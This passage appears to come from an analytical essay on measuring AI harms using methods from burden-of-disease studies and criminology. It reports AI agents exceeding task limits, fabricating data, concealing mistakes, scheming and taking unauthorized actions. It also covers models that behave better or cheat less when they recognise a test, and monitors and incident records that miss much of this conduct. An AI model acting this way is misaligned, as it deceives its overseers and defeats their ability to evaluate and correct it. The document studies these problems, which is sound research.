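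*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest round of the study, which covers 204 countries and territories. The researchers used more than 310,000 data sources, but many countries have no good survey of a particular disease. Statistical models fill these gaps with estimates based on data from other places and years and on related measurements. To express uncertainty, the researchers draw 250 plausible values for each estimate and publish an interval that leaves out roughly the six lowest and the six highest.

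These intervals include only the possibilities that the models allow for. If two countries have no data on a disease, a difference between their estimates may reflect little more than the model's assumptions. Bhutta (2025), in the editorial *Global Burden of Disease 2023*, warns that the study's continued expansion makes accuracy, completeness and external validity harder to achieve. A similar model for AI harms would have even more gaps to fill, because nobody has surveyed most of these harms.

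Another objection is to using one set of weights for the whole world. The team behind the 2010 weights found that people in different countries judged health states in broadly similar ways, but other researchers have disputed how far this justifies a single set. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, surveyed a poor part of Cape Town because it was unclear whether the global weights reflected the preferences of such communities. Losing the use of one's legs, for example, changes daily life more in a place without paved roads or wheelchairs. The weights also depend on the method used, and Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014), in *Review of disability weight studies*, describe studies that differed in whom they asked, how they described the conditions and how they obtained the values. Disability advocates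 object more fundamentally that the unit seems to make a year of a disabled person's life worth less. Its defenders reply that the weights measure loss of health and not the value of a life.

### Weighing crimes

Criminologists have the same problem, since a city where shoplifting falls by 1,000 cases and murder rises by 20 has fewer crimes but is not safer. In the early 1960s, Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang asked police officers, judges and students to rate the seriousness of offences. They used the ratings to assign points to each element of a crime, then added up the points. A minor injury counted 1, an injury that required a hospital stay 7, and a death 26. Adding the points implies that 26 minor injuries are as serious as a killing, which most of the raters would probably have rejected if asked directly.

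The Cambridge Crime Harm Index weights offences without using surveys. Each offence's weight is the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines recommend as the starting point for a first offender. Murder has a starting point of 15 years, or 5,475 days, so it counts as much as about 550 offences with a starting point of ten days. These weights are easy to obtain and come from a public process, but sentences reflect blame as well as harm. Deliberately destroying a stranger's files deserves more punishment than deleting them by accident, although the owner loses the same amount of work. A measure of the harm AI agents cause should probably leave blame out, because their intentions are hard to establish.

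### Severity indices for AI harms

Some researchers try to avoid numerical weights altogether. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, argue that annotators can agree that bodily harm is worse than a financial loss, and a financial loss worse than an inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. Their index is supposed to use only the order of the severity levels. For each level k out of M, it plots k/M against the share of incidents at or below that level, and then takes the area under the curve. With straight lines between the points, the area works out to

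index = (average level − 0.5) / M

The index is therefore just the average level on a different scale. It treats every step between neighbouring levels as equally large, the assumption Vei and colleagues wanted to avoid. They also ranked severity by the group harmed, such as workers or investors, so a trivial harm to a highly ranked group counts for more than a grave harm to a low-ranked one.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, applied the index to 1,498 incidents that the MIT AI Incident Tracker had rated from 0 to 5 in ten areas of harm. Environmental harm had the lowest value because nearly all incidents were rated 1 in that area. It had the highest value on two further indices in the paper, which measure how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five positive levels. These indices are high whenever most incidents have the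 same rating, so they would have been just as high if nearly every incident had been an environmental catastrophe. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity, but they still suggest that the indices can help identify areas that need closer attention. A regulator who followed this suggestion would start with environmental harm, the area in which the incidents had done the least harm.

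A scale with concrete descriptions is more informative. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be over five years. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The researchers described each level for ten areas of harm, two of which appear below.

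| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The columns do not match well. At the bottom of the "substantial" level, one casualty corresponds to a loss of $1 million. At the bottom of the "catastrophic" level, a million deaths correspond to $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level, because Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot study without extending the level below it. They acknowledge this gap and concede that the descriptions may not be equivalent across areas. Their example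 is permanent authoritarian rule, which shares the top level with a million deaths but might be closer in severity to 100 million.

Averaging the levels loses even more information. An expert who is certain that a risk will cause "substantial" harm gives it an average of 3, and so does one who divides the points equally between "negligible" and "catastrophic". For physical harm, the first expects at most 99 casualties and the second expects, on average, at least half a million deaths. This problem may affect the study's own ranking. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers both averaged 3.49. The experts put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second, although the intervals overlap. The probabilities for each level are therefore more useful than the averages, but they are forecasts by specialists in these risks and can't replace counts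 of harm that has already occurred.

### How small weights can decide a ranking

The paired comparisons used in the burden studies could probably work for harms to individual users. Respondents could read about one person who lost an afternoon's work and another whose private messages became public, and choose who was worse off. Researchers could then anchor the scale with questions about numbers of people, for example how many people would each have to lose an afternoon's work for it to be as bad as one person permanently losing their family photographs. The method is less suitable for damage to elections or public trust, because respondents have no single victim to imagine. Reporting such harms separately would be more honest than including them in the same total.

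Even good surveys may leave the order of two systems uncertain. Suppose one version of an agent causes 1,000 minor harms in a million sessions, and another causes 20 grave ones in the same number. With weights of 0.010 for a minor harm and 0.6 for a grave one, the burdens are

1,000 × 0.010 = 10 and 20 × 0.6 = 12

so the version with the minor harms looks better. If the minor weight is 0.015, its burden rises to 15 and the order reverses. The two versions tie at 0.012. Few people could say whether a lost afternoon is 1.0% or 1.5% as bad as the worst outcome on the scale, and an error that small is multiplied by 1,000.

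The developer should therefore publish the number of harms at each level of severity and the weight at which the order changes. A hospital that can tolerate minor interruptions but not a single lost patient record could then apply its own weights. The developer should also check whether unreported harms could change the order. With a weight of 0.010 for minor harms, the order would reverse if users had failed to report more than 200 of them.

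## Estimating conduct that goes unrecorded

A developer cannot tell from users' complaints how many harms went unreported. Criminologists have the same problem with the "dark figure" of crime, the offences missing from official records. Biderman and Reiss (1967) described two views of it in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*. Realists wanted statistics to cover as much of the real crime as possible. Institutionalists held that crime has a valid meaning only through society's organized response to it, so a fight between brothers that nobody would take to the police may not belong in the statistics. Biderman and Reiss concluded that it is more important to find out which events a new data source picks up than how many. For example, a survey that finds many unreported bicycle thefts does not improve an estimate of domestic violence.

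### Three ways to count crimes

Police records miss far more of some crimes than of others. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, American police learned of 73% of robberies but only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. In a town with equal numbers of each, robbery would look about three times as common in police records.

Those shares come from the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), which asks a random sample of Americans aged 12 or older what crimes they suffered in the past six months and whether the police found out. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, report interviews with 152,150 people. They estimate that Americans experienced 7.5 million violent victimizations in 2025, or 25.7 per 1,000 people.

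The survey leaves out crimes against younger children, and it leaves out murder because the victims cannot be interviewed. It also misses crimes that people forget or prefer not to mention. In *Surveys of Population Samples for Estimating Crime Incidence*, Biderman (1967) traced the main difficulties of the first American surveys to the fact that being a victim is rare and usually not very memorable. In 2025, 53% of households took part, and 78% of the people in those households, for an overall response rate of about 41%. The 45 German samples of the same general type in Klingwort and Toepoel's *Effects of survey design features on response rates* (2024) also averaged 41%, ranging from 13% to 86%. If victims are less willing than others to talk to an interviewer, the estimate may be too low, and the published margins of error do not allow for this, as Lohr (2025) points out in *Interpreting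 the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*.

Neither source does well with offences that have no obvious victim. Self-report studies, which ask people what offences they have committed, can cover tax evasion, drug use and illegal gambling, as Senger (1986) notes in *Darkened Figures of Criminology*. But some respondents hide their offences and others boast. Adams, Vetter and Allen (1975), in *Some implications of non-reporting and self-reporting of crime on criminal justice research*, wrote that earlier researchers had seriously challenged the validity of such questionnaires.

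### When the sources disagree

Researchers can check a victim survey by interviewing victims listed in police files and counting how many mention the crime. In one such test in San Jose, California, in the early 1970s, victims mentioned about 90% of burglaries but only about half of assaults. The check covers only crimes the police knew about, and people may more easily forget crimes the police never learned of.

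Researchers cannot match individual answers in the American survey with police records. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) therefore used the survey to estimate how likely each kind of violent offence was to reach the police, and weighted the police records accordingly. A recorded offence with a 25% chance of reaching the police counts as four. They estimated that the police learn of about half of all violent offences and make an arrest for one in five, compared with two in five of the offences in police records.

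Changes in reporting or recording can look like changes in crime. In 2014, inspectors found that police forces in England and Wales had failed to record about one in five of the crimes reported to them. The forces then tightened their recording practice, and recorded violence rose steeply over the next few years, while the national victim survey showed no such rise.

A new questionnaire can also make crime appear to rise. In 2024, the US National Crime Victimization Survey used its old questionnaire and a redesigned one side by side. The old one gave 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people and the new one gave 28.7, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024*. Asher (2026) observed in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out -- Sort Of* that the difference was generally greater for crimes that more often go unreported. Comparing the old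 questionnaire's figure for 2024 with the new one's figure of 25.7 for 2025 gives a 10% rise, but the new questionnaire alone shows a 10% fall, which could be due to chance.

The Justice Department announced a fall of about 25% in violent victimization in 2025 and called it the largest since 1973, as CBS News reported in *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year*. That figure excludes simple assault, and earlier changes were measured with older questionnaires. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports a 9.3% fall in violent crime recorded by police, also excluding simple assault. The two sources may not conflict, because the victimization survey's standard errors allow for a fall of anywhere from about 5% to 41%.

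### The same sources for AI

Developers' disclosures and public incident databases are the closest equivalent of police records for AI systems. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) coded 18 incidents from February to September 2026, most of which happened during training or testing. In some, agents went beyond the limits of their task, and in others they made up data or concealed mistakes. The study could include only incidents that had been observed and disclosed, so it does not estimate how common such conduct is.

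The record of incidents has documented gaps. In the training runs behind two of OpenAI's cases, monitors covered only 20% of the samples. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of four incidents. Independent investigators found signs of agent activity in March, though the developer's account had dated it to May at the earliest. If a monitored 20% were a random sample, 30 detected cases would imply about 150 in all. If the developer had instead monitored the riskiest runs, the total would be lower, so outsiders would need to know how it chose the runs to estimate the total.

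The law closes few of these gaps. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the deception clause in its definition excludes tests designed to elicit deception. Lemieux and Abouzeid write that nearly all the incidents they studied appear to fall outside the definition, though they leave the question to a separate legal analysis. One of their sources, a report by the UK AI Security Institute, also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong, which makes it possible to calculate a rate. Agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, but the institute had switched off some safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

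A better classifier cannot find events that nobody recorded. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) searched five million Texas police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. Their AI classifier found an estimated 99.9% of the mentions with almost no false alarms. But police had recorded only about 3% of the pregnant drivers expected from birth statistics, and they recorded pregnancy far more often when the driver was injured. An LLM judge could likewise read every incident report correctly and still miss most incidents because they were never reported.

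Victim surveys have no established counterpart for AI. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe agents in ordinary use as almost unstudied. The first victims of these agents were individual software maintainers. A survey could ask a random sample of users what an agent did to their files in the past month. Suppose 1% of users lost a file this way, or 50 people in a sample of 5,000. If another 1% wrongly blame the agent or report a loss from an earlier month, the count doubles to about 100. With users' permission, a developer could compare each answer with the session logs, a check that criminologists can't make with the American survey. The AI survey would also have to reach people who don't use the agent, such as a colleague whose shared folder the agent emptied.

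Models' reports of their own conduct are the equivalent of self-reported offending in criminology. Questionnaire answers are only weakly linked to behaviour, which is a reason to distrust these reports. A model also usually has no memory of earlier sessions, so it cannot report how often it did something last month. It can answer questions about the current session, and testers can check those answers against the log.

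A model's explanations are harder to check than its actions. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed several incidents mainly to operational failures, partly because the models had stated in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning had been biased, but it had no reason to revise its finding that its models had carried out the actions. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore treat a model's written reasoning as a criminologist would treat an offender's account, which may not give the real motive.

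### Apparent scheming in public posts

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for incidents of AI scheming in users' online posts. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the user or developer, but also counted related conduct, such as openly ignoring an instruction to stop. From October 2025 to March 2026, they collected posts from the social network X that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation.

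| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a cheap language model screened them | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for credible evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents among these | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 at the start to 319 at the end, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7.

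The study checked its judge, Opus, on only 52 posts. Two experts scored them, and Opus agreed with their consensus (weighted kappa 0.77) slightly better than they had agreed with each other (0.70). But only about 0.5% of the screened posts scored 5 or more, so if Opus wrongly accepted one unsuitable post in 400, about 460 of the 895 accepted posts would be mistakes. A sample of 52 is far too small to rule that out. A constant error rate would not explain the increase, however, because the mistakes would have grown only as fast as the number of screened posts.

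Even if the judge was accurate throughout, the increase does not show that agents became more inclined to scheme. If people used agents two and a half times as much and posted twice as large a share of incidents, the count would rise fivefold even if agents misbehaved at the same rate. Several widely used agent products came out during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no denominator and cannot separate these explanations. They still suggest that such counts can indicate changes in prevalence, but that would require people to post a roughly constant share of incidents.

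Shaffer Shane and colleagues also describe which experiences are missing from their data. Users of X are disproportionately technology professionals and AI enthusiasts. Employees may not be allowed to share transcripts, less technical users may not recognize the behaviour, and people have little reason to post about undramatic incidents. The researchers conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data. The gap is probably widest for scheming in the strict sense, because users whom an agent has deceived do not know there is anything to report.

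### Opportunity, emotion and social bonds

Theories of crime might help to predict where unrecorded incidents occur. Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 11 families of theory with their 18 incidents. Routine activity theory, which explains crime as a likely offender meeting a suitable target with no capable guardian present, fitted well because it requires no assumption about motive. For example, an agent had access to a system it should not have been able to reach, and nobody was monitoring its reasoning.

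General strain theory did not transfer to AI agents, because it explains crime by anger and other negative feelings, which Lemieux and Abouzeid were unwilling to attribute to a model. Theories based on social bonds, such as attachment to other people, did not transfer either. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore propose that concepts about opportunity and control may transfer more readily than concepts about emotion or social bonds.

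The proposal is plausible, but the 18 incidents are weak evidence for it. Lemieux and Abouzeid had decided in advance not to attribute feelings to the agents, so the incidents could hardly have supported a theory about feelings. They also had no comparison cases in which nothing went wrong, so they could not show that incidents are more common where controls are weak. They concede that technical explanations, such as training that rewards the wrong behaviour, fit much of the same evidence. The experiment suggested earlier, limiting the files that randomly chosen agents can open, would better test the role of opportunity.

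If opportunity affects how often misconduct occurs, weak monitoring both makes misconduct easier and leaves less evidence of it. The settings with the fewest recorded incidents could therefore have the most actual incidents.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Researchers can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

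Suppose one list contains 60 incidents, another contains 50, and 20 are on both. The first list then includes 20 of the 50 incidents on the second, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first includes about 40% of those too, and the total is 60/0.4, or 150. In general,

total = (size of first list × size of second list) / incidents on both

The two lists together contain 90 different incidents. The estimated total is 150, so about 60 incidents are on neither list. The 95% interval for the total, which accounts only for chance variation, is about 108 to 192.

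This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one is no more or less likely to be on the other. The estimate depends heavily on how much the lists overlap.

| Incidents on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated number on neither |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 495 |
| 20 | 150 | 60 |
| 40 | 75 | 5 |

If both lists draw on the same news stories, they might share 40 incidents. The estimate would then fall to 75, and the lists would seem almost complete even if the true total were still 150. The overlap will be too small if one list concentrates on chatbots and the other on coding agents, or if nobody notices that two entries describe the same incident. Different definitions also reduce the overlap. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, distinguishes machine behaviour that departs from expectations, behaviour that breaks a formal rule, and behaviour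 that is a crime. Complete lists of the first and third kinds might have few entries in common.

The method also assumes that every incident has the same chance of capture. According to a review that Rafe and Das cite, independence and equal chances are the assumptions that fail most often. Suppose 50 of 150 incidents are dramatic and have an 80% chance of appearing on each list, while the other 100 are dull and have a 10% chance. Each list will contain about 40 dramatic incidents and 10 dull ones. The two lists will share about 32 dramatic incidents and one dull one, so the estimate is 50 × 50/33, or about 76, roughly half the true number. Separate estimates for the two groups would give the correct totals, but the estimate for dull incidents would depend on a single shared incident.

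With three or more lists of incidents, researchers can allow for some dependence between the lists, but they still need an untestable assumption about the incidents missing from all of them. An incident that nobody noticed cannot appear on any list.

The public AI data described here do not meet these conditions. Incident databases draw heavily on news reports, so they are not independent of each other. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected. An estimate combining the two sources would be very large, but much of the mismatch arises because they cover different kinds of incidents. Some incidents also reach the news because of a post on X, which would lower the estimate. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

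A developer could do better with its own logs by auditing a random sample of sessions, as in the earlier example of unreported deletions. Random selection makes the audit independent of user complaints, provided that the auditors don't see the complaints. The audit alone would also give an estimate of the total, because the developer knows what share of sessions the auditors read. Comparing the audit with the complaints would still help show which kinds of incident users overlook. However, both will miss misconduct that users don't notice and auditors can't recognize from the log.

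### Why indirect questions may not work on a model

Researchers who ask people about their own offences can protect them by randomising some of the answers. Each person tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is a confession. If 55% of people say yes, the coin accounts for 50 percentage points, and the other 5 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 10% of people have committed the offence.

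Hiding individual answers works with people because an answer could get a person into trouble, while the overall percentage does them little harm. For a model, the overall percentage might lead its developer to retrain or withdraw it, since all the sessions belong to the same model. Hiding which sessions involved misconduct would not protect it from that.

Testers can also infer the truthful answer despite the coin flip by copying a session and asking each copy the question. If the truthful answer is yes, every copy that follows the rules will say yes. If it is no, about half will, and the chance that ten copies all say yes is 1 in 1,024. People can't be copied, and researchers normally ask them only once.

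Promises of privacy may still affect what a model admits. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that, in follow-up experiments on one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Testers would have to compare the more candid answers with the logs to determine whether they were accurate.

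## Test-takers that recognise or have trained on the test

Claude Mythos 5's greater candour when promised privacy is an example of what psychologists call reactivity, a change in behaviour caused by measurement itself. People answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good, and they behave better when they know someone is watching. They may also have practised the questions beforehand. Like reactivity, this makes their scores a poor guide to what they do elsewhere, although the change happens before the test rather than during it.

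### Remedies for human test-takers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to describe oneself in ways that others approve of. Psychologists try to detect it with lie scales, which are sets of flattering statements that are hardly ever true. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes an item from a 1960 scale: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Someone who agrees with many such statements is probably exaggerating. But in 1983, Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared people's self-descriptions with their spouses' descriptions of them, and found that correcting for lie-scale scores mostly made the match worse. Some people accurately describe themselves as conscientious and kind. Consistency scales, which repeat a question in other words, are better at catching careless answers than flattering ones.

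Exam boards use parallel forms, which are different sets of questions of equal difficulty, to reduce the effect of practice. In a 2007 meta-analysis of 134,436 people, John Hausknecht and colleagues found that retaking an ability test raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or four IQ points. The gain was larger when people took the identical form again. Boards also keep questions secret, which becomes harder the more often they reuse them. In 2002, the organisation that runs the GRE, an American admissions test, withdrew the computer version in China, South Korea and Taiwan because candidates had memorised questions and posted them online.

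The best way to avoid observer effects is to measure behaviour without an observer. In 2014, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues reported that staff in a Canadian hospital used hand-cleaning dispensers two to three times as often when a hygiene auditor was in sight. They could measure the difference because the dispensers counted each use automatically, but this method works only for behaviour that leaves a trace.

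### Answers that make a model look good

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) presented the first well-known evidence of social desirability bias in language models. They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of one to 20 questions, starting a new session for each batch. A single question reveals little about where it comes from, but when given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time.

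As the number of questions per batch increased from one to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 out of 5 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile. Between batches of one and ten, the average shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 0.18 for the older Llama 2.

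Larger batches also let a model match its answers to each other, which could explain part of the shift. But telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey had about the same effect as a batch of five, even when it was asked one question at a time. The shift was also not just a growing tendency to agree, since it was 1.15 standard deviations when all items were worded positively and still 0.54 when all were reversed. Agreement would raise the first figure and lower the second, so their average, about 0.85, is a rough estimate of the bias towards favourable answers.

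The scores from single questions do not show the model's true personality. Most were close to 3, the middle of the scale, where indiscriminate answers also end up. Testers also cannot correct for socially desirable answers by subtracting a standard amount, because later work on 50 models found that the size of this bias differs between models. *The Personality Trap* (2026) takes the 2024 result to mean that personality questionnaires partly measure this bias instead of stable traits.

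Lie scales are unlikely to help with AI models. The item about always admitting mistakes can detect false answers from people because psychologists know that hardly anyone always does so. But a developer may have trained its model to always admit mistakes, in which case agreeing would be accurate. Testers would have to check the answer against the model's conduct, which would make the lie scale unnecessary.

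### Test questions in the training data

According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that it had inadvertently mixed several standard benchmarks into GPT-4's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and they can estimate how much it inflates a score by comparing a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. *CleanScore* (2026), which presents a method for auditing benchmarks, describes a study that did this with deliberately contaminated models. Models trained on the test questions did 18.7 percentage points better on the originals, relative to a clean model. For models trained only on the legitimate practice questions, the difference was −1.2 points.

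A model that has memorised an answer may also recognise the question in other words, so paraphrases can underestimate the inflation. Newly written questions avoid this, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones. Suppose a model answers 82% of the old questions correctly and 70% of the new ones. An older model, released before the benchmark existed, scores 55% and 50%. The new questions seem to be about 5 points harder, which leaves

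(82 − 70) − (55 − 50) = 7 points

of inflation. With 500 questions in each set and unrelated errors in the two models, the 95% margin is about 8 points either way, so even this difference could be chance. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends a whole panel of older models for measuring difficulty. Difficulty matters because easy questions are more likely to turn up online, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) also argues. Someone who simply compared leaked with unleaked questions would mistake some of that easiness for memorisation.

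*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set prevents only one. Another kind arises during the test run, for example when an agent with web access comes across the answers, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is published. None of the documents the paper examined addressed all five kinds. However, two outside coders often disagreed about how to classify them (median kappa 0.21), so the finer details are uncertain.

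### Recognising a test

A model that has never seen a question can still recognise it as part of a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Private tests were as easy to recognise as public ones. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

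*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 12 models distinguish tests from ordinary use, using a more varied collection of 746 records. The AUC, here the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three large American developers did better than its predecessors. One source of error is that 11% of the variation in ratings was due to which model wrote the ordinary conversations. All the judges found those written by Claude the most natural. The method also assumes that models answer honestly when asked whether something is a test, which nobody has checked.

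A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so researchers also count unprompted remarks. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, which the company called an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares remarks in tests with remarks in ordinary use and warns that silence is not evidence that a model is unaware. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by the internal activity of all six models they examined. That activity may reflect the format of the prompts, and it need not affect what the models do.

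Anthropic now looks for such effects inside its models. In the system card, the report released with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the company judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

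If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the result can understate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use, and the error grows with the share of runs in which it recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test runs, and never when it recognises the test. If it recognises the test in 43% of runs, all ten cases come from the other 570, where the rate is 1.8% instead of 1.0%. If it recognises the test in 95% of runs, the rate in the remaining 50 is 20%. Recognition can also make the result too high, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may act more recklessly than it would in ordinary use.

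### The same task with two labels

To measure reactivity directly, testers can present the same task once as a test and once as ordinary work:

reactivity = rate of a behaviour in the test version − rate in the ordinary version

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave models 20 tasks, most of them harmful requests. They presented each task as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and as a standalone request. They also wrote each task in two ways, since any change of wording can change an answer, and collected seven answers per version, for a total of 840 answers per model (20 × 3 × 2 × 7).

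OLMo-3-Instruct, an open model, refused 59% of the time under the evaluation label, 55% under the live label and 48% under neither. It gave harmful help in 3.6% of answers under the evaluation label and 7.1% under the live label. Three other models refused more often under the live label, by 9 to 20 percentage points, and a fourth by a smaller margin. When a second LLM judge labelled the same answers, OLMo's pattern remained but most of the contrast with the other models disappeared. Twenty tasks are too few to establish how any of these models reacts, but the results give good reason not to assume that a test always makes models look safer.

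In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different labels or none. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of unlabelled requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Nayan and colleagues warn that benchmarks overstate safety, but on average the models were slightly safer under the "real" label than under the "graded" one. Their measure gives only the size of this gap, so a report should also state its direction. They also found that a model's ability to detect tests mostly did not predict other signs of evaluation awareness, so measuring detection cannot replace measuring behaviour.

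In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added a sentence telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

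The main weakness of the design is that a model may recognise both versions as tests. If recognition is the only way the label affects behaviour, then

observed difference = difference in recognition × effect of recognition

Suppose recognising a test lowers a model's cheating rate by 20 percentage points, and the model recognises 95% of the versions labelled as tests and 80% of those presented as ordinary use. The observed difference in cheating is 0.15 × 20, or 3 points, so a tester could easily conclude that the model hardly reacts to tests. Telling a model that the situation is real may even make it suspect a test, since users seldom say so. Testers should therefore report how often the model takes each version for a test, along with the difference in behaviour.

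Making a test more realistic can make it harder to recognise, but only for some tasks. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated coding sessions for the UK AI Security Institute. On everyday tasks, the best model could pick the simulated session out of a pair only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models still recognised the tests of whether they would sabotage safety research, because the task was unusual. Souly and colleagues point out that such a task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, in which case the test remains informative. That argument holds only until models do such work routinely.

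### Replaying ordinary conversations

Williams and colleagues used a method closer to the hospital's self-counting dispensers. They took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. In these replays, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising an evaluation at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. After release, OpenAI compared its forecasts with what the models did. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

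For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for a behaviour that occurred 35 times per 100,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. Outsiders also cannot access the private conversations, and forecasts from a public collection were less accurate.

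### When the developer can train on the measure

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that AI differs from earlier cases of gaming a measure because models adapt to the test directly. A teacher who teaches to the test has to understand it and change the lessons, and the pupils may not cooperate, whereas a developer can reward a model during training for doing well on the benchmark. The essay goes too far in claiming that models adapt while being evaluated. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, and the developer decides whether the result affects the next round of training.

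A developer that never trains on a test can still inflate a model's score by using the test to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally honest and the standard error of measurement is 4 points. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 7.5 points too high. Scoring the chosen version on a second test that was not used to choose it would remove this bias.

Defenders of the comparison with human testing can reply that coaching and high-stakes exams create a milder form of the same problem. I think they are right about tests of knowledge, because someone who has practised every kind of arithmetic question has learned arithmetic and will also do well on a parallel form of the test. Tests of conduct are different, because a model trained on many honesty tests may learn to be honest only in situations that resemble them. New questions that also look like a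 test would not reveal this. Job applicants do something similar in interviews, but a developer can adjust a model thousands of times until its answers are right and then deploy a million copies.

Fable 5.2 may be an example of a model trained on tests similar to those used to assess it. It hardly ever cheated in most of the environments peralice built to tempt agents, but it did cheat on a flawed task from an ordinary coding benchmark. This is only one task, and the post does not establish that training on similar tests caused the difference. A developer could investigate by reserving some tests of conduct that look like ordinary work and not using them to train the model or choose between versions. It would have to replace these tests regularly, because a test becomes part of the model's development once the developer changes the model in response to a result.
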